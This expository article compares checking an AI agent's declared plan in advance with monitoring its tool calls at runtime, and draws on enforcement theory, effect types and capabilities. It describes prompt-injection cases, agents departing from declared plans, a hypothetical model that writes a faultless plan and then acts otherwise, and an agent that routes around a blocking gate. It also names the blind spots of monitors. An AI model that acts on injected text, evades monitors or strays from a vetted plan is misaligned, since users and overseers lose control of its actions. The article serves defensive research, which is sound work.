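# Checking an AI agent's declared plan in advance versus monitoring its actions

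## What an agent declares and what a monitor sees

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools and reading their results. The tools let it edit files, query databases, send email or move money, and some of those actions are hard to undo. To guard against harmful actions, a static check examines the agent's declared plan (a text, program or graph that states what the agent will do) before the agent acts, and accepts or rejects it. A runtime monitor examines each action as the agent attempts it, and can allow, block or change it. Both compare behaviour with a policy, the rules that define acceptable behaviour. Neither examines the model's motives. The declared plan is supposed to commit the agent regardless of what happened inside the model while it wrote the plan.

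People can do this checking themselves, but they do it badly when there is a lot to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of those requests and over time stopped looking closely at what they were approving. Anthropic built an automatic monitor to take over the approvals. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on most plans would use it by default from 14 August 2026.

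### The working cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the core cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with given arguments. If it responds with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of calls.

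A tool call is a short piece of structured text. In one of Bolin's examples, the call names the tool `shell` and supplies two arguments, the command `cat README.md` and a working directory. The harness runs the command and returns the contents of the file. Because the model only writes requests and the harness carries them out, a monitor can check each request before it is executed.

Because of this cycle, the user's request, the earlier calls and the text of a file that a stranger wrote all end up in the same growing prompt. The harness labels each item by role to indicate how much weight it deserves, but the model still has to read all of them to do the task.

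### Three sources of harm

Agents sometimes cause harm through honest error. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents, which understand the goal but overstep their authority, from mistaken ones, which misjudge what an action will affect. "Honest error" covers both here because the difference hardly matters when checking actions.

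In a prompt injection, an outside attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an inbox in which one email contains an order to forward all files to the attacker. A human reader may have no way to notice such instructions. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration using an algebra quiz with five printed questions. One version of the PDF also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but available to software that extracts the text. Claude and Codex both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda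 found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people using them.

The remaining possibility is a model that pursues a goal of its own against the user's wishes. When Anthropic described its monitor, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats the model as a possible attacker. That seems sensible even to someone who doubts the threat, since a barrier that stops a hostile model should also stop a careless one from doing the same thing.

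A monitor can block a dangerous action whichever of these causes produced it, but whether a plan check catches the problem depends heavily on the cause. An honest error is often visible in the plan. An injected instruction usually doesn't appear there, because the agent writes the plan before it opens the poisoned file. A model with bad aims can write a faultless plan and then do something else.

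### Side effects and information flows

The harm also comes in two kinds, which call for different checks. A side effect is any change that an action makes outside the computation, such as a deleted file or a sent message. An information flow is the passage of information from one place to another, and it can do damage even when each action along the way looks proper. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that loads passwords from a configuration file while debugging a program, and then includes them in an outgoing email. The user wanted both the debugging and the email, but didn't want the passwords to pass from one to the other. Odersky and colleagues make the same complaint about permission systems that approve one step at a time, because an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and give it away in a later one.

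### Forms of declared plan

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions (a₁, …, aₙ), each drawn from the agent's set of tools. In practice, agents declare their intentions in several less uniform ways, and a machine can check only some of them.

Agents most often declare their plans in prose. Codex gives its model a tool named `update_plan`, which takes a plan and an optional explanation as arguments. A person or another language model can read such a plan, but a program cannot prove anything about it until somebody translates it into a formal language. That translation can be wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated English into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, and between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A proof about a mistranslated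 plan is worse than no proof, because people will believe it applies to the original plan.

A typed program avoids the translation. Odersky and colleagues built a system in which the agent writes a short Scala program instead of issuing separate tool calls. A compiler checks the program before any of it runs, and rejects it if it would use a file, network connection or other resource in a way that its types forbid.

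A plan can also take the form of a graph. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent describe the plan's stages as nodes and its tool calls as edges, each with a condition that must hold before the agent may make the call. In one example, the agent plans how to handle a request to cancel an airline reservation. It will look up the booking, compute its age, and then cancel if the booking is at most 24 hours old or refuse if it is older. The airline's policy also requires the agent to confirm that the passenger has not yet flown any of the flights. The plan omits that step, and the verifier finds the omission without calling any tools.

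The last kind of declaration comes from a tool's developer rather than from the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, a prose description and an input schema, and may have an output schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose one required argument is a string giving the location. Software can check a call against that schema mechanically, which would catch a missing location but not the wrong city. A tool may also carry annotations, for example that it only reads data or that its changes are destructive, but the protocol does not ensure that these are true. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post about annotations acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The post distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which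 something enforces.

### When a declaration binds

An agent can declare a harmless plan, pass the check and then ignore the plan. To measure how often this happens, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three language models to write plans. They then put each plan in the prompt of an ordinary agent loop, which was still free to choose each next action. A rule-based program compared the plan with the actions. It counted a run as faithful if every step it could score occurred in the declared order, and it ignored extra actions in between.

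On three of the four benchmarks, which covered household tasks in a text simulation, web browsing and software repair, Oota and colleagues report that only about 22–45% of runs kept the declared structure, though their detailed results include a figure of 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair. Agents kept to longer plans less often. In the household simulation, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37–50% of runs and plans of six or seven steps in 5–21%. These percentages are rough, since the program agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed only modestly with each other. The measure is also generous from a safety point of view, because a run that follows all five steps of its plan but sends an unplanned email between the third and the fourth still counts as faithful.

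In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found something similar for plans that people write into an agent's instructions. They examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight variations of plan. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Their compliance score is the geometric mean of three fractions, which measure how many planned phases occurred, how many occurred in order and how far the run kept to planned phases. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction. Devstral-small kept to the order but added phases of its own, while DeepSeek-V3 added almost none but often left out planned ones. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations. Both experiments used small or older models, and the strongest current ones may well follow plans more faithfully. Even so, a security check cannot rely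 on a tendency to comply, because it doesn't guarantee that the agent will.

Some mechanism outside the model has to hold the agent to its plan. The simplest is to execute the declaration itself, as Odersky and colleagues' harness does by running only the program that the compiler accepted. Another is to let the plan control which step comes next. Oota and colleagues did this in a second condition, where a separate executor for each type of plan imposed the structure. In the work of He and colleagues, the agent is by default free to depart from its verified graph, and a runtime monitor is meant to catch departures that would break a rule.

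### What the monitor receives

An execution's trace is the sequence of its completed actions, each recorded with the tool, the arguments and the result. When the agent proposes another call, the monitor in *Soteria* adds it to the trace and blocks the call before it runs if any rule would then fail. After a permitted call runs, the monitor compares the result with what the tool guarantees.

Some monitors see less. Anthropic's is a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into approving an action, and removes tool results because they can contain injected text. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor cannot tell whether the identifier came from a database query or the agent made it up. The monitor in *Soteria* can use tool results, and it evaluates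 logical formulas rather than reading prose, so injected text cannot persuade it.

A monitor observes only one execution, however rich its inputs. It does not receive the calls the model would have made if a file had contained different words, and the formal theory of monitors shows exactly which rules it cannot check as a result. The airline plan has one branch for recent bookings and another for old ones. A static check examines both, but it cannot determine in advance how old today's booking will be. If the booking is 26 hours old, the monitor can record that the agent refused to cancel it, but not what the agent would have done at 23 hours.

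### A contract, a summary and Maria

An office task adapted from a scenario in Odersky and colleagues illustrates both checks. An agent with four tools must read two versions of a confidential contract, summarise the changes and email the summary to a colleague, Maria.

| Tool | Input | Result | Change outside the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read file | a file name | the text of the file | none |
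| Summarise | one or more texts | a shorter text | none |
| Look up contact | a name | an email address | none |
| Send email | an address and a message | a confirmation | a message leaves the company |

The agent declares five steps: read the old version, read the new version, summarise the differences, look up Maria's address, and send the summary to that address. The company trusts the agent's model and the summarising tool with the contract. An outside firm runs the contact directory.

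The side-effect rule forbids the agent from emailing anyone other than Maria. The information-flow rule forbids it from passing anything in the contract to anyone other than Maria. The rules overlap, but an email to someone else containing only the word "hello" breaks only the first. If the agent types the contract price into the contact directory's search box, it breaks only the second, because it discloses contract information without sending an email.

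Each source of harm could arise in this task. The directory may list two Marias, and the agent may choose the wrong one. A check that only compares the recipient with the directory's answer will not catch that mistake. The new version of the contract may contain an instruction in invisible text, like the sixth problem in Howard's quiz, to send a full copy to an outside address "for the archive". Or the model may try to leak the price through a channel that nobody thought to watch. None of the tools is alarming alone, but together they provide access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and Model Context Protocol uses it to explain why a tool's risk depends on the other tools available with it.

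Before the agent opens either file, a static check can establish that the five declared steps contain one email and that its address comes from the directory, but it cannot detect the invisible line. A monitor can stop the extra email that the line triggers, because the outside address appears in the arguments, but it can only use information from this one contract and this one run.

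## Which rules each kind of check can enforce in principle

A monitor sees only one run, and how much this limits it depends on the rule. "Never email anyone except Maria" concerns a single run, and one wrong email is enough to show a violation. "Maria eventually gets the summary" also concerns a single run, but the monitor can never conclude that the agent broke the rule, because the agent might still send the summary later. "What the agent does must not depend on the price in the contract" compares several runs, so no single run can show whether the agent complied. The theory that distinguishes these cases was developed for ordinary programs, and only part of it applies to agents.

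### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a rule that something required eventually happens. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define both in terms of traces. Write P̂(σ) when the trace σ obeys the rule, and ¬P̂(σ) when it doesn't. The rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which recovery is impossible:

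for every σ with ¬P̂(σ), there is a finite prefix σ′ of σ such that ¬P̂(τ) for every τ that extends σ′.

Once the agent has emailed the wrong person, nothing it does afterwards makes the trace acceptable. The rule is a liveness property if every finite trace can still turn out well:

for every finite σ, there is a τ that extends σ such that P̂(τ).

The wording of a rule can obscure whether it is a safety or a liveness property. "The program never stops" is a liveness property despite sounding like a prohibition, because any finite trace could go on forever. The deadline makes "Maria gets the summary within an hour" a safety property, even though it sounds like a duty. Once an hour has passed without a summary, nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule. Many rules combine safety and liveness, for example "send Maria the summary eventually, and never send it to anyone else".

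### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied what a monitor can enforce when it watches a program's steps and can respond only by stopping the program. Such a monitor needs a predicate P̂ that accepts or rejects traces (sequences of program steps), and Schneider showed that P̂ must meet three conditions.

1. The program obeys the rule exactly when each of its possible traces satisfies P̂ on its own. If Π is the set of those traces, the rule holds for Π if and only if P̂(σ) for every σ in Π.
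2. If P̂ rejects a finite trace, it rejects every continuation of that trace. The monitor can't let a bad trace pass in the hope of a later repair, because the program might stop before making the repair.
3. If P̂ rejects a trace, it already rejects some finite prefix of it. Otherwise the monitor would need forever to reach its verdict.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce any other kind of rule. Schneider did not prove that such a monitor can enforce every safety property, and there are some it cannot enforce.

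A check that judges each trace on its own cannot enforce rules about information flow, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different. Agent guardrails share this limit, which matters most for noninterference. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) surveyed six guardrails and found none that compares one run with another.

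For the rules that remain, Schneider described a simple enforcement device called a security automaton. It consists of states and transitions between them, each labelled with the actions that trigger it. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the current state has a matching transition. If so, it allows the step and updates the state. If not, it stops the program.

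Schneider's example forbids sending a message after reading a file. For the office task, the rule becomes "no email after reading the contract", and the automaton needs two states. It starts in *unread* and moves to *read* when the agent reads either version of the contract. Any other action leaves it in *unread*. Once in *read*, it stays there after every action except sending an email, for which it has no transition.

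Suppose the agent looks up Maria's address, emails her that a summary is on its way, reads both versions and summarises them. The automaton stays in *unread* for the lookup and the email, moves to *read* when the agent opens the old version, and stays there. The monitor permits the whole trace. If the agent instead follows the plan it declared (read, read, summarise, look up, send), the automaton moves to *read* at the first step. It has no transition from *read* for a send, so the monitor stops the agent just before it sends the summary.

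The rule therefore forbids the task the user asked for. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks all enforce something stricter than the absence of leaks, so they also reject some harmless traces. A more useful automaton would allow an email from the *read* state if it goes to Maria's address, which the monitor would have to remember from the lookup. Neither version stops the agent from typing the contract price into the directory's search box, because neither treats a search as a way of sending information. Schneider warned that whoever writes the automaton has to identify every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

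Agent monitors still use this design. *Sapien* (2026) generates a policy from the user's request, compiles it into an automaton, checks each proposed tool call against the current state, and updates the state when the call returns. *VIGIL* (2026) describes itself as part of the same line of work, but it writes its rules as logical formulas over the whole trace and uses a solver to decide each case.

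A halting monitor cannot make anything happen. In Schneider's example, a customer has just paid a seller. An automaton can block everything the seller does except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a harness can reject an agent's final answer until the agent has emailed Maria, because "no final answer before the email" is a safety property. It cannot prevent the agent from working forever without sending the email.

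### Rules about whole programs

A static check has a harder task because it receives a program instead of a trace and must judge all possible runs before any of them happens. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compared static checks with monitors and with program rewriting, which alters a program before running it. The paper modelled programs as Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer with unlimited memory. The input arrives while the program runs, so it isn't known beforehand.

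The static check must always finish and must always be right. Rules that allow such a check are called *decidable* properties of programs. For example, "the program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time. The checker can run the program for 100 steps on every input of that length, which would be absurdly slow but would eventually finish.

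Without the number, no checker can always predict whether a program eventually stops. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about that program. Alan Turing proved this result, the undecidability of the halting problem, in 1936.

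The same difficulty applies to prohibitions. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper was written. A checker that could clear every safe program would settle that conjecture and many others.

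Static checks avoid the problem by rejecting some good programs. For example, a checker for whether a program eventually stops could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps. It would never accept one that runs forever, but it would reject many that stop later. Pérez-Acle thinks this is often acceptable for a gatekeeper, which needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The impossible cases are also rare among ordinary programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from programs designed to cause it. This is somewhat reassuring about honest errors, but less so about attacks.

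Another way around undecidability is proof-carrying code, in which the program's author supplies a proof that the program obeys the rule and the checker only has to verify the proof. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a rule that is undecidable for programs alone can be decidable for programs that come with proofs.

Monitors can enforce more rules, including some that computability theorists call *co-recursively enumerable* properties. For these rules, some procedure detects every program that breaks the rule in finite time but may run forever on a program that obeys it. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which the computer starts. One could test a program by simulating it on more and more inputs for longer and longer. If the program ever writes to the boot sector, the search will eventually detect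 it; otherwise, the search goes on forever. Pérez-Acle compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, which is informative only when it sounds.

A monitor avoids the endless search because it doesn't have to show in advance that the program will never write to the boot sector. If the program is about to write there, the monitor stops it.

Hamlen and colleagues showed that this class is only an outer limit, because real monitors can't enforce some of the rules in it. Sometimes the monitor's response would itself break the rule. For example, a monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce a rule that they must never stop. In other cases the monitor acts too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back, so it waits for the program to declare that it has finished. The rule is that these declarations must be true. To judge a declaration immediately,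 the monitor would have to determine whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. If it waits for the program to use the resource again, it detects every false declaration, but by then the service may have lent the resource to another program. A monitor faces the same choice when an agent declares that it won't touch a file again.

### The Secret File Policy

A program rewriter must produce a program that obeys the rule. If the original already obeyed it, the new version must behave equivalently. A rewriter can enforce the rules a monitor can, by inserting the monitor's checks into the program, and it can also enforce rules that no monitor can.

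Hamlen and colleagues give the example of the Secret File Policy. A directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and untrusted programs are allowed to list the directory. A program obeys the policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A program that prints the number of files in the directory violates the policy, because it prints 7 when the secret file is present and 6 when it isn't. But a monitor can't detect the violation from the output 7, since a program that always prints 7 would produce the same output and obey the policy.

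A monitor can't reliably detect this kind of leak by running a second copy of the program on a directory without the file and comparing the two runs, because equivalent runs may not match step by step. If one copy prints something and the other is silent, the monitor can't determine whether the silent copy has stopped or is just slow, and it could wait forever. Rules against such leaks are therefore unenforceable even for a monitor that only has to detect violations, not prevent them.

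A rewriter can easily solve this by replacing the listing operation with one that omits the secret file. A program that ignored the file behaves as before, and the counting program now prints 6. The rewriter doesn't need to determine which programs would have leaked. A harness could do the same for an agent by removing the file's name from the listing before adding it to the prompt.

Rewriting also has limits. The table shows whether four rules from Hamlen and colleagues can be enforced when the check must handle every possible program and must not reject any that obey the rule.

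| Rule | Static check | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file were absent | no | no | yes |
| Stops on at least one input | no | no | no |

### Why a monitor can do everything a static check can

A monitor can enforce every rule in the table that a static check can, even though the static check examines every branch of a program and the monitor only one run. In Schneider's 2000 paper, the monitor could not read the program, and Schneider left open how much power it would gain by doing so. Hamlen and colleagues let it read the program by treating the program's text as the first event in every trace. The monitor can then run the static check itself as soon as the program loads, and stop the program if the check fails. This check always finishes, because all static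 checks do.

A monitor can enforce every rule that a static check can, because it can include that check. Hamlen and colleagues warn that this theorem doesn't make analysing programs in advance unnecessary. A monitor usually slows the program down, which a static check doesn't do, and it may discover a violation arbitrarily late, and only in the runs where it occurs. Suppose an agent deletes the old version of the contract and then tries to upload the new one to an outside site. The monitor can block the upload, but somebody still has to undo the deletion. A check of the plan would have found the upload before either file was touched. However, Hamlen and colleagues observe that some rules a static check could enforce are simpler to monitor, and simpler code has fewer bugs.

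The theorem also assumes that both mechanisms get the same information. If the static check reads source code and the monitor gets only the compiled version, which omits some of the detail, each may enforce rules that the other can't. With agents, the two mechanisms rarely get the same information. For instance, Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code receives none of the agent's prose, so it could not check a plan written as prose.

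### What counts as an agent's program

Applying the theorem to an agent requires deciding what counts as the program. If the harness runs only code that the compiler has accepted, as in Odersky and colleagues' system, that code is the program and the theorem applies to it directly.

In the ordinary agent loop, the agent's future behaviour isn't written down in any form that people can analyse. It depends on the model's weights, the harness, the tools, and whatever the tools return. Mathematically, this is still a program with inputs, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) treats it as one, with the model's random choices as extra input. The paper proves that no algorithm can predict, for every agent and every input, whether the agent will run a dangerous program. The proof uses an agent that asks its computer to run some harmless program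 and, if that program finishes, to run a dangerous one. Predicting what this agent will do requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes, which is the halting problem. The difficulty comes from the tools, since each step of the model itself is a bounded computation.

Real agents have limited context and time. Franco and Gershenson show that these limits make the prediction decidable but PSPACE-complete, even for someone who has a full description of the agent. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and the known general methods can take exponentially long. Pérez-Acle similarly concludes that time limits make every rule checkable, but that a checker that is always right must work for about as long as the limit allows on some programs, so it might as well run them.

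These are worst cases, unlike an ordinary agent summarising a contract. A more basic obstacle in practice is that nobody can read a large model's weights and prove which tool calls it will make. The theorem assumes that the monitor can read the program, but this access is therefore of little use in an ordinary agent loop. The monitor can instead read the declared plan in advance, but the plan is only a prediction of what the agent will do unless the harness enforces it.

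When the harness enforces the plan, a static check can do more than the theory's impossibility results suggest, because those results concern languages that can express any computation. The plan for Maria's summary has five steps and no loops, so a checker can go through all of it. The designer of a plan language can keep the static check decidable by leaving features out of the language, but agents will then be unable to express some tasks.

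### Monitors that hold actions back

Most monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti and colleagues studied *edit automata*, monitors that can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it didn't attempt. These abilities let a monitor enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

A halting monitor can't enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit, because a program that hasn't performed one yet might still do so. An edit automaton can enforce it by suppressing every action while falsely indicating to the program that each has succeeded. If the program performs the audit, the automaton releases all the suppressed actions in order. If it never does, none of its actions are ever visible from outside. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

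Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that suit this method *infinite renewal properties*. An infinite trace obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely release the actions it has held back. Every safety property qualifies, and so do some liveness properties. "Whoever opens a file must eventually close it" does not qualify if there are at least two files. A program could open file A, open B, close A, open A again, close B, and so on forever. It closes every file it opens, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release the actions it has held back.

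The method also requires the monitor to simulate the actions it holds back. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should never have sent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds that the theory leaves unclear how an edit automaton and the system it monitors would interact in general. This is a serious problem for agents, because the result of each call goes into the prompt for the next one. A monitor could hold back a file deletion if it also hid the file from later listings, but to hold back a web search it would have to invent the results.

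Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a gate that must decide on each tool call before the call takes irreversible effect. Such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose acceptable prefixes it can recognise. Ray's example of a rule it can't enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton would hold the payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrived. The gate must either allow the payment, though the confirmation may never come, or block it, even for agents that would have confirmed. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't let it enforce any more rules. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) studies other monitors with partial control, which can add actions but not prevent them, or remove actions but not add them.

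The classical theory also assumes that the monitor can tell whether an action breaks the rule, which does not always hold for agents. A monitor can check "no more than £500 a day to any one recipient" by keeping a running total. But to check "no personal information in emails to outsiders", it needs a judge, usually another language model, which will sometimes make mistakes.

The classical theory also includes little about what a program does after the monitor blocks one of its actions. A blocked agent usually tries something else. Ray tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted prompt injections, using a small seven-billion-parameter agent. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. With a gate run by a three-billion-parameter judge, they succeeded in 4, but the gate blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent's success rate on its real tasks fell from 25% to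 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. In those 5 runs, the agent was refused and then did what the attacker wanted by a route it had not taken before. Larger agents might react differently, but the result shows that recordings of an unmonitored agent are not enough to tell how a monitored one will behave.

### Actions a monitor can only observe

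Schneider had noticed that some safety properties can't be enforced by any monitor, such as the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property because any violation shows in a finite trace. But the violation happens when enough time passes, and a monitor can't stop time from passing.

Basin and colleagues built this observation into the theory by dividing actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only-observable* ones, which it can see but not prevent. They compare two rules for a computer system. The first forbids logins for at least three time units after a failed operation. The second requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request, unless it has stopped. Both are safety properties. The monitor can prevent logins and deliveries, but not failures or clock ticks.

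The monitor can enforce the login rule. When it detects a failure, it starts counting ticks and blocks logins until enough of them have passed. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because the trace is still acceptable after a request and three ticks, and when the next tick breaks the rule, the monitor has no action left to block.

Schneider gave only an upper limit on the rules that a monitor can enforce by halting a system, and Basin and colleagues give the exact conditions. Such a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets three conditions. Every violation must already be beyond repair at some action that the monitor could have prevented. A program must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of some acceptable one. Doing nothing must be acceptable. For rules written as finite automata, software can test whether a monitor could enforce them and then generate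 the monitor, although the test is PSPACE-complete. No general test exists for rules written as pushdown automata, which are more expressive because they add a stack as memory.

In the office task, the monitor controls the agent's emails but can only observe the clock, incoming messages and colleagues' changes to the contract. It can enforce "Once Maria loses access to the project, send her nothing more" without controlling who has access, because the violation would be an email. It can't enforce "Maria gets the summary by five o'clock", because it can't stop the deadline from passing before the agent sends the email. Replacing the deadline with a number of steps makes the rule enforceable, as Schneider pointed out for waiting times, but perhaps not in the way the user hoped. Suppose Maria must get the summary within fifty tool calls. If the agent hasn't sent it after forty-nine, the monitor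 can stop the agent unless the next call is the email. Stopping the agent prevents a violation, but Maria doesn't get the summary.

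## Declaring side effects and permissions in types

Type checkers are static checks that programmers already rely on every day. An ordinary type checker can establish that the email tool receives an address and a message, but it doesn't track that calling the tool sends something out of the company. Effect systems add side effects to types, and capabilities add permissions. TACIT, the Scala system by Odersky and colleagues, combines the two.

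### Effects in a function's type

*Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987) proposed languages in which every expression has a type, which describes the value it may return, and an effect, which describes its possible side effects. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) presented the idea as a way to program parallel computers, with the aim of speed rather than security. If a compiler can tell from their effects that neither of two expressions writes to memory that the other reads or writes, it can run them at the same time. The original effects therefore described memory use, but the same method works for reading files and sending email.

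Writing a function that sends email doesn't send anything. The email leaves only when some code calls the function, perhaps in a distant part of the program. An effect system therefore attaches the effect to the function's type, as what Lucassen calls a latent effect, and counts it at each call. Wadler and Thiemann (2003), in *The Marriage of Effects and Monads*, give a compact notation. A function from A to B whose body may have the effects σ has the type A –σ→ B, and "e : A ! σ" means that evaluating e yields a value of type A with no effects beyond those in σ. The rule for calling a function is:

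if f : A –σ→ B ! σ₁ and x : A ! σ₂, then f(x) : B ! σ₁ ∪ σ₂ ∪ σ.

The three sets cover the effects of working out which function to call, of working out its argument, and of running its body.

Suppose that `readFile` has the latent effect {read}, `summarise` has none, and `sendToMaria` has the latent effect {send}. Merely naming a function or a file has the empty effect, ∅. Applying the rule from the inside out gives:

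1. readFile("new") : Text ! ∅ ∪ ∅ ∪ {read} = {read}
2. summarise(readFile("new")) : Text ! ∅ ∪ {read} ∪ ∅ = {read}
3. sendToMaria(summarise(readFile("new"))) : Confirmation ! ∅ ∪ {read} ∪ {send} = {read, send}

If the policy allows only {read}, the checker accepts the program that stops after writing the summary and rejects the one that emails it. The checker needs the types of the three functions but not their code, and it never opens the file.

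The set is an upper bound on the program's effects. Lucassen's example is a conditional expression, which runs one of two branches depending on a value the checker doesn't have, so the checker has to count the effects of both. A program that emails Maria only if the price has changed therefore has the effect {read, send} even when the price is the same. A set also has no order, so {read, send} could describe a program that sends first and reads later. This means a plain effect system can't express Schneider's rule against sending after reading. *ETAS* (2026), which presents an effect-typed language for agents, notes that agents' safety policies restrict the order of actions as well as who may perform them.

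Effect labels can also be too coarse. In the programming language Haskell, every operation that does input or output has a type marked IO. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses this to confine a calculator whose code a language model writes. The surrounding program expects an integer, so if the model's code runs a system command, its type includes IO and the compiler rejects it. But IO lumps all input and output together, as Wadler and Thiemann point out, so the same mark would cover both reading a contract and emailing it. *Language-Based Agent Control* gets finer distinctions by having developers define their own effect types. In one example, the agent may use three approved operations and any code without effects, and it can pass those operations only entries from DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

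Programmers don't have to write all these annotations themselves. Tate and Leijen (2010) designed a system that infers effects such as *pure* and *io*, so adding a print statement to a function changes its type automatically. Even so, *Scoped Capabilities for Polymorphic Effects* (2022) observes that few languages check effects, despite hundreds of papers on the subject. It attributes this to the way effects spread, since a function has the effects of every function it calls, directly or indirectly. This is most troublesome for functions that take other functions as arguments. For example, `map` applies a given function to each item in a list, so it has whatever effects that function has, and its type needs a variable to stand for them unless the language uses capabilities instead.

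### The confused deputy

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, explains the need for capabilities with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote it.

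Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used Tymshare's permission to write statistics and was supposed to use the user's permission to write debugging output, but it could not specify which permission a request relied on. The operating system accepted the request because one of the two permissions covered it. Authority that a program can use without holding or presenting anything that grants it is called *ambient authority*.

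Having the compiler check file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user would supply a reference to the output file. The compiler would write using these references and never handle a file name. A user without a reference to the billing file could not supply one. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a Unix equivalent, in which a launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

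An agent with a general email tool resembles Hardy's compiler. It acts with the user's authority on text that comes partly from strangers, and the tool can send to any address in that text. If the agent holds only a capability to email Maria, nothing in the contract can turn it into a capability to email someone else.

An agent that has to write to both Maria and a supplier holds two references, and an injected instruction may still cause it to use the wrong one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns how untrusted inputs influence trusted actions.

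### Capabilities in types

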